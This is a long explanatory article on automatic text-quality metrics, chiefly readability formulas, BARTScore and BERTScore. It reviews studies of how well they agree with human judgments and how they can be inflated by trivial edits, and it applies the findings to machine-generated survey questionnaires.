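Very short texts can score outside the usual range of readability scales. Relari's *Flesch Kincaid Readability*, a documentation page for an LLM evaluation tool, reports a Reading Ease of 116.1 and a grade of −1.45 for its example, "The cat sat on the mat." The question "Why?" would score 121.2, with a grade of −3.4.

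In questionnaires, it is also unclear what to count as a sentence. Stenger, Olson and Smyth (2023), in *Comparing readability measures and computer‐assisted question evaluation tools for self‐administered survey questions*, applied six readability measures to 150 questions and found notable differences between the measures. Some question formats, such as batteries (several items that share an introduction), also required decisions that had large effects on the scores.

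Suppose a survey battery contains the question "How satisfied are you with each part of the bus service?" followed by the items "Fares", "Routes" and "Drivers". Its Reading Ease score is 83.9 if the program counts everything as one sentence and 94.5 if it counts each item as a separate sentence. Scored separately, "Fares" gets 121.2 and "Drivers" gets 36.6, because "Drivers" has two syllables instead of one.

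### Better scores from worse sentences

Tanprasert and Kauchak showed that a program could easily exploit the grade formula. They took the output of five systems that simplify news sentences and made six kinds of trivial edit, such as inserting a full stop at random or replacing the longest word with "the". They repeated each experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

The output of a system called Dress-Ls had a grade of 5.02. Inserting a full stop at random in every sentence lowered it to 1.42, and replacing the longest word with "the" as well lowered it to 0.16. The same changes might turn the bus question into "How the are. You with the bus fares?", which has a Reading Ease of 118.2 and a grade of −2.2.

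Other metrics didn't reliably detect the damage. BLEU, calculated against human simplifications, fell from 0.237 to 0.171 after the most destructive combination of edits, but SARI, which was designed for simplification, fell only from 0.363 to 0.360. Adding a full stop to one sentence in ten gave Dress-Ls a grade of 4.54, better than a rival system's 4.78. BLEU barely changed after that edit.

A developer who rewards a model for low grade-level scores may get choppy sentences, or sentences that leave out the difficult part, even though a modern LLM is unlikely to insert full stops at random. The rival system in this test wrote the shortest sentences of the five, averaging 12.4 words, without splitting any. Tanprasert and Kauchak infer that it deleted material instead, which may explain its low BLEU score.

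They recommend reporting average sentence length and syllables per word separately, instead of combining them into a grade. A reader can then see whether a system used shorter words, shorter sentences or both. They also cite an earlier comparison of 30 metrics in which these two averages correlated better with human judgments than the grade did.

### Can the formulas find difficult survey questions?

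Lenzner tested readability formulas on 71 pairs of real survey questions. Each pair had a problematic version and an improved one, and a formula succeeded if it scored the problematic version as harder. Fifteen pairs came from publications on questionnaire design. The other 56 came from Q-Bank, a database of questions pretested on people. The original versions of these 56 had problematic terms or were overly complex.

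| Pairs | Number | Reading Ease | Flesch-Kincaid | Gunning Fog | Dale-Chall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71 | 51% | 49% | 39% | 38% |
| From publications | 15 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Q-Bank, problematic term | 34 | 53% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Q-Bank, overly complex | 22 | 64% | 64% | 41% | 36% |

None of these results differs significantly from the roughly 50% expected by chance. The two Flesch formulas did best on overly complex questions, as one might expect, but they got only 14 of 22 pairs (64%) right.

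The formulas fail because they can penalize or miss changes that make a question clearer. In one example, people didn't know what "health organization" covered, so the question was changed to say "government health organization". The extra word made the question clearer but worsened its scores. In another, adding a reference period helped people answer but made the question longer. In a third, the only change was from "expert" to "doctor". Some people had misunderstood the "expert" version, but each of the four formulas gave both versions the same score.

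Sentence structure can also affect how easy a question is to follow, even when its length stays the same. Lenzner compares two 34-word versions of a question about opposing an unjust law. One begins "How likely is it that if a law was considered by parliament", and people have to read 28 words before they reach the main verb. The other begins "How likely is it that you" and is much easier to follow, with the verb coming after 13 words.

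The Fog and Dale-Chall scores may have been miscalculated. The usual versions of these formulas use the *percentage* of hard words, such as 12.5, but Lenzner's notes print them with the *share*, such as 0.125. If the software used the formulas as printed, hard words would barely affect either score, and both would mostly measure sentence length. That would explain why the two agreed on 95.8% of pairs even though one counts syllables and the other uses a word list. It would also help explain their low success rates, since clearer questions are often longer. The Flesch results don't have this problem.

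The results for all four formulas are also limited because nobody had tested the two versions of each question against each other in a survey, so some of the "improved" versions may not have been better. Lenzner still thinks it reasonable to trust survey experts and pretests over the formulas. With 71 pairs, the true success rate of Reading Ease could plausibly be from about 39% to 62%. The study also left out pairs that fixed a question by splitting it into several, so it doesn't test whether the formulas can detect double-barreled questions.

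Earlier studies that Lenzner reviews give the formulas some support. Payne (1949) found that the order of the answer options affected seven of 16 questions, and that those seven had worse Reading Ease scores than the rest. Across 250 US counties, Kimball and Kropf (2005) found more unrecorded votes where the ballot instructions had a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade. But Converse (1976) found no significant link between Reading Ease and how often people gave no opinion, even among the least educated. Harmon (2001) found that harder questions had more "don't know" answers in two of four data sets, but in one of the other two, questions with higher Fog scores had fewer.

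So there may be a weak connection across many questions, perhaps because complicated subjects tend to need both longer words and more thought. But someone revising a draft needs to know which of two wordings is easier. Lenzner, whose test is more relevant to that choice, concludes that designers should not use the formulas to test or revise draft questions.

One formula, Homan-Hewitt, is meant for single sentences. It counts unfamiliar words and words of more than six letters, and measures the length of each main clause, including everything attached to it. Lenzner left it out because it was validated on material for elementary school pupils and no commercial software included it.

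### How well do they match people's judgments of longer texts?

The formulas do better on longer texts. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 traditional measures and six based on trained models with human judgments in five English datasets. The table shows Kendall correlations for some of these measures, with positive values meaning agreement. "Hard words" is the number of difficult words in the text. The LLM judge is Llama 3.3 70B, which rated readability from 0 to 100.

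| Dataset | Average words | Reading Ease | Flesch grade | SMOG | Hard words | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 66 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Book and encyclopedia excerpts | 199 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 144 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Explanations by people | 99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
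| School science material | 183 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The formulas measure something that people notice, but on four of the five datasets, a simple count of one kind of feature did at least as well as the popular formulas. For GPT-4's explanations, even total word count had a correlation of 0.46, because the model tended to write more for advanced readers.

The two grade formulas have their lowest correlations on the shortest texts, which fits the warnings about minimum length. This isn't strong evidence, because their highest correlations are on the next-shortest texts. All the texts are also much longer than a survey question.

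The "human judgments" also differ in kind. For the excerpts, about 1,100 people compared pairs of texts. The school material is labeled with the grade it was written for, and the scientific summaries with the level of complexity an expert writer was aiming for. A formula could match these intended levels without matching how hard readers find the text.

Belem and colleagues also studied why people rated 90 of the explanations as they did. Wording was the most common reason. But raters often justified a high school or graduate rating by saying that the topic belonged to that stage of education, and an elementary rating by mentioning helpful examples or analogies. An analogy makes a text longer, and none of the formulas can measure whether it helps the reader.

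Ease of reading is only one aspect of quality, and in some kinds of writing it has little to do with overall merit. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, used two sets of school essays, about 1,800 arguing about the usefulness of computers and about 1,600 telling a story about patience. Readability scores and other surface features generally didn't correlate strongly with grades from people, ChatGPT or Llama. Those models are now several generations old, but that doesn't affect the result for human graders.

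### When the choice of formula decides the winner

Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *Making Knowledge Accessible*, asked two LLMs to rewrite biomedical abstracts in plain language and compared the results with rewrites by human experts. The human benchmark came from a collection of 750 abstracts. For every measure except Reading Ease, lower means easier:

| Measure | People | Mistral Small 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
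|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| SMOG grade | 14.2 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
| Reading Ease | 39.8 | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| Gunning Fog grade | 13.0 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Dale-Chall grade | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

The LLMs' text was more readable than the experts' according to Flesch-Kincaid, but less readable, and by a larger margin, according to Dale-Chall. If a paper reported only one of these formulas, its conclusion would depend on which one.

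Githinji and colleagues attribute the split to lists of familiar words. That explanation fits Dale-Chall but not Fog, which normally counts syllables. The Dale-Chall figures also seem inconsistent with the reported share of difficult words, which was 61% in the human versions and about 50% in the LLM versions. With 61% difficult words and the human versions' average sentence length, the standard formula gives a grade of about 14.4, not the reported 9.4. They may have counted difficult words differently, but the human advantage on Dale-Chall needs checking before anyone relies on it.

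Agreement among several readability formulas doesn't necessarily add much evidence, because they may all just be measuring word and sentence length. Five of the six formulas in the study correlated with one another at 0.7 or higher, while Dale-Chall correlated with the rest at only 0.4 to 0.6.

A lower grade also doesn't show that a rewrite kept the meaning. Qwen had the best Flesch-Kincaid grade, but its versions were less similar to the originals than Mistral's or the experts' on BERTScore (0.89, against 0.91 for the other two). BERTScore compares texts using a language model's representation of their words. If a rewrite drops an important warning, the patient is worse off even though the text is easier to read.

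### Two uses in 2026

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, a study of how LLMs' answers change when the conversation around a question changes, combine three numbers into one readability score:

- length = 1 − words / 1,000, with a minimum of 0
- ease = Reading Ease / 100, limited to between 0 and 1
- grade = 1 − Flesch-Kincaid grade / 12, with a minimum of 0

The score is the average of its three parts, so shorter, easier text always scores higher. Two of the parts use the same counts of words, sentences and syllables, so those counts largely determine two thirds of the score. Set A scores 0.88 and Set B scores 0.90.

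Kondrup and colleagues say the scale runs from 0 to 1, but their printed formula sets no upper limit on the grade part. The answer "No." has a grade of −3.4 and would score 1.09, above the stated maximum, although it is the ideal answer to very few medical questions.

Their own results are a reason not to treat the score as a measure of quality. On two sets of maths problems, more readable answers were more often correct. On health questions, and on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, more readable answers tended to do worse. Length is a possible reason, since hard maths problems may lead to long workings and more mistakes, whereas a medical answer may need more words to cover everything the graders look for. The score can't separate length from difficulty because length is one of its three parts.

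For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) collected 11,055 written answers from 15 LLMs. They calculated five readability indices adapted to Spanish, since weights fitted to English wouldn't suit Spanish text. They used the indices only to describe style, not to rank the models.

Models that wrote denser prose got higher correctness scores, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the team controlled for answer length. Models that wrote longer answers also got higher correctness scores (a rank correlation of 0.78), partly because longer answers contained more of the points that the scoring rewarded. With only 15 models, a weaker link between dense prose and correctness could still exist.

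The indices were useful for describing how the answers differed. On one index, where higher scores mean easier text, the experts' reference answers averaged 45.2 and the models' answers 40.3. The gap was widest on simple questions, at 52.5 for the experts and 42.8 for the models, and almost vanished on the most complex ones. The models apparently gave elaborate answers to questions that experts answered plainly. Manrique and colleagues could report this without claiming that easier legal prose is better.

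### When a grade level is a fair requirement

A grade level can be a legitimate requirement when a text has to suit people with limited reading skills, as with patient leaflets, ballot instructions and surveys of the general public. Githinji and colleagues note that patient materials frequently exceed the recommended levels, and a formula is a quick way to find the texts with the highest grade levels in a large collection.

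A requirement of this kind sets a maximum grade. If a clinic wants leaflets at grade 6 or below, a leaflet at grade 4 isn't better than one at grade 6, and it may be missing information. In the biomedical study, the experts' versions averaged grade 12.7 on Flesch-Kincaid and the LLMs' about 11.7. That difference wouldn't matter to the clinic, because typical texts from both would be more than five grades above its limit.

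The rule should name the formula, since Set A could meet a grade 6 limit under Flesch-Kincaid but exceed it under Fog. It may also need exceptions for words the text must use. IPMA-HR reports that some experts advise against SMOG for tests of job knowledge because technical material contains so many long words. A health survey that must name a medicine has the same problem.

Passing the test doesn't show that people understand the text. The cloze test checks this more directly, and Allan et al., in *Using readability formulae for examination questions*, describe it as the other main way to assess readability. People try to guess the words missing from a passage, so the result depends on actual readers. Questionnaire designers can ask a few people to explain each question in their own words.

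Questionnaires sometimes need to be checked for difficulty, since people who have compared LLM-pretested items have complained that some required too high a reading age. But scoring each question separately gives unstable results, and pooling the questions to reach 100 words can hide the hard ones. Suppose a bus survey has 12 questions like "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?" and a 13th that asks about "affordability" instead. The pooled text has 104 words and a Reading Ease of 88.9, not far below the average for comics, but a passenger who doesn't know the word "affordability" can't answer the last question.

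## What does BARTScore measure, and when does it agree with people?

A readability formula gives the question "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?" the same score after someone scrambles the words. BARTScore should give the scrambled question a much lower score, because it measures how well a trained language model predicts the words, and words in the wrong order are hard to predict.

The model is BART, which Facebook researchers released in 2019. It takes one text as input and predicts another, one token at a time. The researchers trained it to do this by having it restore passages they had corrupted.

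Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) introduced the score in *BARTSCORE*. They reasoned that a good text should be easy to generate from its source or from a good human-written version. If BART reads a text x, the score of a text y with m tokens is:

BARTScore = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | earlier words of y, x)

A program gives BART the finished text, records the probability BART assigns to each word given x and the words before it, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Probabilities are at most 1, so the score is at most 0. A score nearer 0 means that the text was easier for BART to predict.

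Suppose BART reads a short description of a bus survey and gives the four words of "Is the bus good?" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Ignoring the question mark, the score is:

(log 0.5 + log 0.8 + log 0.9 + log 0.1) / 4 = (−0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 − 2.30) / 4 = −0.83

Replacing "good" with "punctual" improves the question, because "good" could also refer to things like the seats or the fares. But "punctual" is a rarer word, and if BART gives it a probability of 0.01, the score falls to −1.41. In a 100-word text, the same replacement would lower the score by only 0.02.

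### Four directions

The score depends on which text BART reads and which it predicts. Yuan and colleagues describe four options:

| Direction | What BART reads | What BART predicts | What the score should reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to output | The source text | The generated text | Factual correctness and relevance, but also fluency and coherence |
| Reference to output (precision) | A human-written reference | The generated text | Whether the content of the output fits the reference |
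| Output to reference (recall) | The generated text | The reference | How much of the reference's content the output covers |
| Average of precision and recall | Each in turn | The other | Overall similarity in meaning |

Suppose an expert's questionnaire asks about fares, routes and drivers, and a generated one asks only about fares. The fares question is easy to predict from the expert's questionnaire, so precision may be high. Recall should be lower, because nothing in the generated questionnaire makes a question about drivers likely. Both scores need the expert's questionnaire as a reference, and only BARTScore's source-to-output direction works without one.

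Users also have to choose a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. Yuan and colleagues tested three: the original BART, one fine-tuned to summarize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and one they trained further on 30,000 examples of paraphrases. The summarization checkpoint usually agreed better with people than the original did. The paraphrase training helped with translation but made the score worse at detecting factual errors in summaries, probably because a summary isn't a paraphrase of a whole article.

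The last option is to add a prompt, a short phrase such as "in other words", before the text that BART predicts. For translation, the team tested its phrases on an earlier year's data and chose "such as", which raised the correlation with human judgments of German-English translations from 0.205 to 0.238. For other tasks, they averaged the scores from dozens of phrases. Nearly all the phrases improved agreement with human judgments of how much content two texts shared, but few did so for judgments of factual correctness.

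### How BERTScore differs

People easily confuse BARTScore with BERTScore, which uses the older model BERT and always needs a text for comparison, normally a reference. BERT turns each word into an embedding that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then finds the closest match for each word in the other text:

precision = average, over words in the output, of the highest cosine similarity to any word in the reference

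recall = average, over words in the reference, of the highest cosine similarity to any word in the output

Users usually report the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Is the bus punctual?" and the output is "Is the bus on time?", BERTScore can match "punctual" with "time" because their embeddings should be fairly similar. BARTScore uses the probability BART assigns to each word of the output, given the reference, instead of matching words. Here that includes the probability of "on" after "Is the bus", and then of "time" after "on".

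Most pairs of texts get a high BERTScore, so the range is narrow. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a study of story generation, scaled BERTScore to 0–10 and found that 32 system configurations all fell between 8.02 and 9.08. Ratings by LLM judges ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The two measures still ranked the configurations similarly (Spearman correlation 0.70), so a small difference in BERTScore can matter.

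BERTScore's high values can mislead people who read them as percentages. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), people rated how well simplified legal sentences kept their original meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with these ratings among the metrics tested, but it was higher than the human rating for 82% of the sentence pairs. Someone who accepted every simplified sentence scoring above 0.8 would probably accept some whose legal meaning had changed.

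### Why the numbers have no absolute meaning

A BARTScore of −2 is neither good nor bad in itself. He, Zhang and colleagues show this clearly, though it wasn't their purpose, in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022). They scored the same 100 human-written news summaries in all four directions with two checkpoints:

| Direction | Summarization checkpoint | With paraphrase training |
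|---|---|---|
| Source to output | −1.38 | −2.11 |
| Reference to output | −2.72 | −4.02 |
| Output to reference | −3.25 | −3.75 |
| Average of the last two | −2.98 | −3.89 |

The same summaries score between −1.38 and −4.02, depending on the settings. Precision is higher than recall with one checkpoint and lower with the other. If one paper reports −2.7 for one model and another paper reports −3.3 for a different model, the gap may come only from a difference in settings.

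Subject matter affects the score too. A correct but unusual name can have a low probability, so a report full of names may score worse than a vaguer one. Scores are therefore comparable only if the checkpoint, direction, prompt and set of tasks are the same, and even then a higher score means only that BART could predict the text more easily.

### The original results

Yuan and colleagues compared how well BARTScore and other metrics agreed with human judgments on 16 datasets of translations, news summaries, and sentences generated from data about hotels and restaurants. The judgments covered seven qualities, including fluency, coherence and factual correctness. BARTScore did best in 16 of 22 tests.

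In the table below, "best version" is the version of BARTScore with the highest correlation in each row. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, COMET is trained on human ratings of translations, and PRISM is another score based on a model's probabilities. Translation figures are Kendall correlations and the rest are Spearman correlations.

| Test | Original BART | Best version | BERTScore | Best rival |
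|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, average of 7 language pairs | 0.281 | 0.337 | 0.317 | 0.339 (COMET) |
| Summaries: coherence | 0.322 | 0.448 | 0.284 | 0.284 (BERTScore) |
| Summaries: factual correctness | 0.311 | 0.401 | 0.110 | 0.345 (PRISM) |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.248 | 0.378 | 0.193 | 0.254 (PRISM) |
| Summaries: informativeness | 0.264 | 0.368 | 0.312 | 0.326 (ROUGE-1) |
| Summaries: coverage of the reference | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.440 | 0.498 (ROUGE-1) |
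| Sentences from data, average of 3 datasets | 0.190 | 0.270 | 0.193 | 0.219 (PRISM) |

These were good results for 2021, especially since BARTScore needs no human ratings for training. But the correlations are modest. A Kendall correlation of 0.337 means the score ordered about two thirds of translation pairs the same way people did.

The count of 16 also depends on which version is used. The original BART, with no fine-tuning or prompt, beat every rival in only seven of the 22 tests. A single version picked in advance is unlikely to do as well as the best of several.

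The highest Spearman correlations, up to 0.70, came from a set of news summaries by seven systems. Yuan and colleagues say the systems were easy to tell apart by quality, so this was an easier test than choosing between two good LLMs. Another test measured how often BARTScore identified the factually correct summary sentence in 373 pairs. The summarization checkpoint was right for 83.6% of pairs, and people were right for 83.9%.

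BARTScore's agreement with people on factual correctness also depends on the text being scored. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the summarization checkpoint had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with human judgments. For one-sentence summaries from the XSum dataset, the correlation was only 0.18, and with the original BART it was 0.01. The checkpoint was trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which may have given it an advantage on the first set. A version of BART also wrote all the XSum summaries, so BARTScore may have missed errors that the same kind of model tends to make. However, the other metrics did badly on XSum too, so these summaries may just be hard to judge.

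In the translation tests, BARTScore's agreement with people varied less with reference length than that of other metrics. However, the shortest references in that analysis had 15 words, and a typical survey question is about half as long.

### Raising the score without improving the text

Correlations on ordinary texts can't show what happens when a text is bad in an unusual way. He and colleagues therefore damaged good texts on purpose. BARTScore usually fell as it should, for example when they replaced sentences with irrelevant ones or added "not". But some changes raised it. These are average scores for the news summaries, using the summarization checkpoint:

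| Change to the summary | Source to output | Reference to output | Output to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.38 | −2.72 | −3.25 |
| Replaced with the whole article | −0.37 | −3.02 | −2.83 |
| Last four words repeated 10 times | −1.49 | −2.12 | −3.25 |
| Last four words repeated 30 times | −1.09 | −1.45 | −3.25 |

A copy of the article is useless as a summary, but it gets a high BARTScore because it is very easy to predict from the article. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them fixes this because each additional token lowers the score, but it also favors summaries that are too short.

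Repetition raises the average because BART soon gives the repeated words high probabilities. In the earlier example, "Is the bus punctual?" scored −1.41. If the question appears twice and BART gives each word a probability of 0.95 the second time, the score rises to −0.73, which is better than the −0.83 for a single "Is the bus good?" He et al. recommend reporting a measure of repeated n-grams alongside scores like this one. Distinct-n or Self-BLEU could also reveal such repetition.

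Every direction except output to reference sometimes failed to lower the score when the end of a summary was cut off. Output to reference also resists the repetition trick, because BART is predicting the reference, which hasn't changed. But for the same reason, it can miss damage to the output's grammar. It failed tests that removed small words such as prepositions, and the version with paraphrase training failed to penalise summaries whose sentences were in the wrong order.

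He et al. don't conclude that people should abandon these metrics. BLEU passed all of their translation tests, yet it agrees less well with human ratings than the newer metrics. Current LLMs also rarely produce extremely damaged text. The tests matter more when a developer trains a system to get a high BARTScore or picks the highest-scoring of many outputs, since either could favour these faults.

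### Models that like their own writing

If a score depends on what one model finds predictable, that model's own writing should have an advantage. He and colleagues tested this with two sizes of BART and two sizes of T5, a similar model from Google. They fine-tuned all four to summarise news, then used each one both to write summaries and to score them:

| Model used for scoring | BART-base's summaries | BART-large's | T5-small's | T5-base's |
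|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.27 | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| BART-large | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| T5-small | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.23 | −0.36 |
| T5-base | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.23 |

Each of the four models gave its own summaries the best score. The team had no human ratings of these summaries, but the models can't all be the best system.

Liu, Moosavi and Lin tested this on a larger scale in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023), with 20 scoring models from the BART, T5, GPT and Cohere families and 500 articles from each of two news collections. Models again tended to score their own output highly. The bias was strongest when the scoring and writing models matched in both size and fine-tuning. It was weaker when the scoring used a human reference instead of the source article.

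They also found that, without references, most versions of BARTScore gave higher scores to longer summaries, even though the formula averages over words. Versions fine-tuned on XSum's one-sentence summaries didn't show this effect. Whether longer answers score higher can therefore depend on how the checkpoint was trained.

Liu and colleagues then compared the scores with human ratings on samples of about 100 summaries. With references, the six versions of BARTScore had Spearman correlations from 0.15 to 0.49 with the share of a reference's facts that a summary included. Without references, the standard summarization checkpoint had correlations of 0.16 with ratings of fluency and 0.26 with ratings of factual consistency, well below the 0.36 and 0.38 that Yuan and colleagues reported for it on the same benchmark. The later study used summaries from fewer systems, and its samples are too small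 to show which figures are more typical, but the lower figures are another reason not to assume that the original results carry over.

Few people now use BART to write questionnaires, so this bias towards a model's own output is less direct for today's LLMs. It could return if someone replaced BART with a newer model in BARTScore. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the same bias in LLM judges and suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation.

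### When human writing scores worse

Deutsch, Dror and Roth make a more general objection in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022). A metric that scores an output using only the source has the same information as the system that wrote the output, so one can also use the metric to generate text by searching for the highest-scoring output. If people treat the score as the goal, the best possible system is the metric's own model, and text better than that model's can score lower because it is different.

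They tested this with Prism-src, which calculates the average log-probability of a translation given its source. BARTScore's source-to-output direction does the same calculation with BART instead of a translation model. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad *Kater*, a word that means both "hangover" and "tomcat". A translation in which the man has "one powerful cat" scored −0.4, higher than the human translation with "quite a hangover", which scored −1.6.

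On German-English translation, all but one of the systems they compared also scored higher than the human translations. They then translated the same texts with the Prism-src model and used BERTScore to measure how similar each system's output was to these translations. These similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores. Scoring with Prism-src was, in effect, comparing each system's output with a reference that Prism-src had written.

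Deutsch and colleagues recommend using such scores to study how systems behave rather than to decide which is best. However, Ito and colleagues mention an earlier study suggesting that a translation model can correctly rank systems that are, on average, better than it is. A weaker model may therefore still be useful for evaluating stronger systems, but a user can't tell from the score alone whether an unexpected phrase is a mistake or an improvement.

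### Giving serious errors more weight

BARTScore's average gives every word equal weight, but people care much more about some errors than others. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022) introduced BARTScore++ in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* to try to correct this. In one of their examples, the reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday", and the output "Jerry went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday" scores −3.81.

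The method finds the word with the lowest probability, here "Jerry", and tries deleting it, replacing it or inserting another word. It keeps the change that gives the best BARTScore and then repeats the process. In the example, it ends with "Mike went to the bookstore with my friend Thursday", which scores −1.24. The improvement of 2.57 is the estimated cost of the obvious errors. The remaining gap between the corrected sentence and a perfect copy of the reference is the estimated cost of minor ones, such as "went" instead of "goes". The final score is:

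BARTScore++ = −(weight₁ × cost of obvious errors + weight₂ × cost of minor errors)

If both weights are 1, the corrected sentence's score cancels out, and the result is the ordinary BARTScore minus the score of a perfect copy. The method can therefore improve the ranking of outputs for the same reference only by weighting the two kinds of error differently.

Such weighting can help with errors like that of a Chinese-English system that translated a word for "diverse" as "more yuan", the currency. The ordinary BARTScore gave this translation about the same score as another without the error. BARTScore++ did best in 20 of 25 tests, but the gains over the ordinary score were mostly small. On translation from five widely used languages, the average Kendall correlation rose from 0.107 to 0.115. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method relies on BART to identify errors, so it can inherit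 BART's mistakes. If BART treats "punctual" as an error because the reference has "good", the method would make a better question look worse.

### Text from newer models

Gao, Jiang and colleagues used BARTScore on the output of much larger models in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia-Style Survey Generation* (2023). The surveys are short encyclopedia articles about topics in language technology. Articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and two sizes of LLaMa 2 scored between −4.81 and −4.28 when compared with human-written ones.

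GPT-4 had the best score, but the prompt mattered as much as the model. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 scored −4.66, worse than the larger LLaMa 2 model given an example article (−4.48). Adding the example and a description of each section raised GPT-4's score to −4.28. The example came from the same collection as the references, so some of the gain may come from matching their style rather than from better content.

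Another metric, UniEval, scored GPT-3.5's articles highest, while BARTScore put them near the bottom. The two experts in the study rated only GPT-4's articles from the best setting, so the experiment can't show whether BARTScore ranked the models correctly.

More recent comparisons of related metrics give mixed results. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that BLEU and BERTScore agreed with human scores much less than LLM judges did on answers to statistics questions. The paper treats BERTScore's small variation across models as a sign of consistency, but it could equally mean that BERTScore distinguished poorly between them. By contrast, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that conventional metrics beat LLM judges on descriptions of computer code, though their correlations with human judgments were below 0.5.

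Comparing meanings doesn't always work better than counting shared words. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German legal problems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with human grades on 45 answers, while similarity between sentence embeddings had a correlation of 0.32. The graders worked from a model solution, and precise legal terms matter in such answers, so word overlap was unusually likely to work well. It probably doesn't have this advantage with survey questions, which can cover the same point in many ways.

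### Applying it to questionnaires

The following is inferred from how BARTScore works and from its results on other kinds of text, not from tests on questionnaires.

The first problem is that a good questionnaire can differ from the reference. Suppose the bus company uses Set A, which asks about fares, routes and drivers, as its reference. A generated questionnaire might ask "How often is your bus late?", "Do you feel safe at the bus stop?" and "Can you usually find a seat?" The company might learn more from these questions than from Set A. But each set is hard to predict from the other, so the generated questionnaire would probably score badly in both directions. Three copies of the fares question would score much better on precision.

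More references would help, but people could write far more good questionnaires about a topic as broad as a bus service than anyone could collect. The problem is smaller for summaries because the article limits what a good summary can say.

Using only the topic avoids the need for a reference, but a prompt such as "Write a survey about buses" gives BART very little information for predicting the questions. The score would therefore depend mostly on how common the wording is. Stock questions would tend to score higher, as "Is the bus good?" did against "Is the bus punctual?" Ito and colleagues make a related point about stories, where a good output has to contain things that aren't in the prompt. A metric that checks whether the output matches the prompt can't judge whether those additions are good.

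BARTScore might give some faulty questions lower scores by accident. In "Do you agree that fares are unfairly high?", the loaded word "unfairly" is probably hard to predict and would lower the score. But the unexpected word "off-peak" might also lower the score of "How satisfied are you with the off-peak bus fares?", even though it makes the question more precise. A double-barreled question could even score higher because of its fault. If the reference asks about both fares and routes, the last two words of "How satisfied are you with the bus fares and routes?" may be easy to predict, which would raise the average.

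BARTScore also depends on how people divide the text. If they score a questionnaire as one long text, the repeated opening of each question in Set A becomes easy to predict after the first time. Set A would then probably score higher than Set B, the reverse of their order on the diversity scores. Set A is the better set, but it would score higher because of its repetition, and three identical questions would score higher still. If people score each question separately, the repetition no longer helps, but the score also can't detect that two questions mean the same thing.

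BARTScore makes more sense when the aim is to match a particular text. If a company has a tested English questionnaire and wants to check a machine translation from Spanish back into English, the original is a natural reference, and the evidence from translation is more relevant. A low score could help a translator decide which questions to check first, but it wouldn't show whether the original questions were worth asking.

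## Do automatic scores agree with human ratings of generated questionnaires?

Most of the evidence so far comes from dialogue, summaries, stories and translation. A few studies have applied similar scores to questionnaires or test questions and had people judge the results. The most useful of these, *Qsnail* (Lei, Pang and colleagues, 2024), collected 13,168 Chinese questionnaires that people had written on two online survey platforms, then tested how well machines could produce new ones.

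### How Qsnail scored questionnaires

Each generator received a research topic, such as changes in people's hometowns, and usually a list of research aims. The platforms didn't store the original writers' aims, so ChatGPT inferred them from the finished questionnaires.

One generator was BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. It returned the best-matching questionnaire from the collection. The others were language models, all far behind today's: a Chinese GPT-2, Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The team tried several prompts, including one where the model first wrote an outline, and fine-tuned three of the models. In total, there were 13 machine configurations.

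The main repetition score is Distinct-n turned upside down:

Rep-n = 1 − Distinct-n

Lei and colleagues also report a Diversity score, and their figures match the product of Distinct-2, Distinct-3 and Distinct-4, multiplied by 100. If we join the questions in each bus questionnaire into one string, as in their formula, Set A has a Diversity of 11/23 × 12/22 × 13/21 × 100, or 16. Set B, which repeats no bigram, gets the maximum score of 100, well above the average of 59 for the questionnaires that people wrote for the platforms.

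The team calculated four other kinds of score:

- For relevance, they compared the questions with the topic and aims using sentence embeddings and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.
- For repeated meaning, they counted questions whose embedding had a similarity above 0.95 with that of an earlier question.
- For answer options, they measured how similar the options' embeddings were to the question's.
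- For the questionnaire as a whole, they used BLEU with the human-written questionnaire as the reference.

Three graduate students then evaluated the output for 50 cases without knowing its source. They rated each questionnaire from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, quality of the answer options, question order and coverage of background questions such as age. They also judged whether a user would accept it.

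### A good questionnaire about the wrong subject

Here are the results for human writers and six of the 13 machine configurations:

| Source | Diversity | Relevance | Specificity | Options | Order | Accepted |
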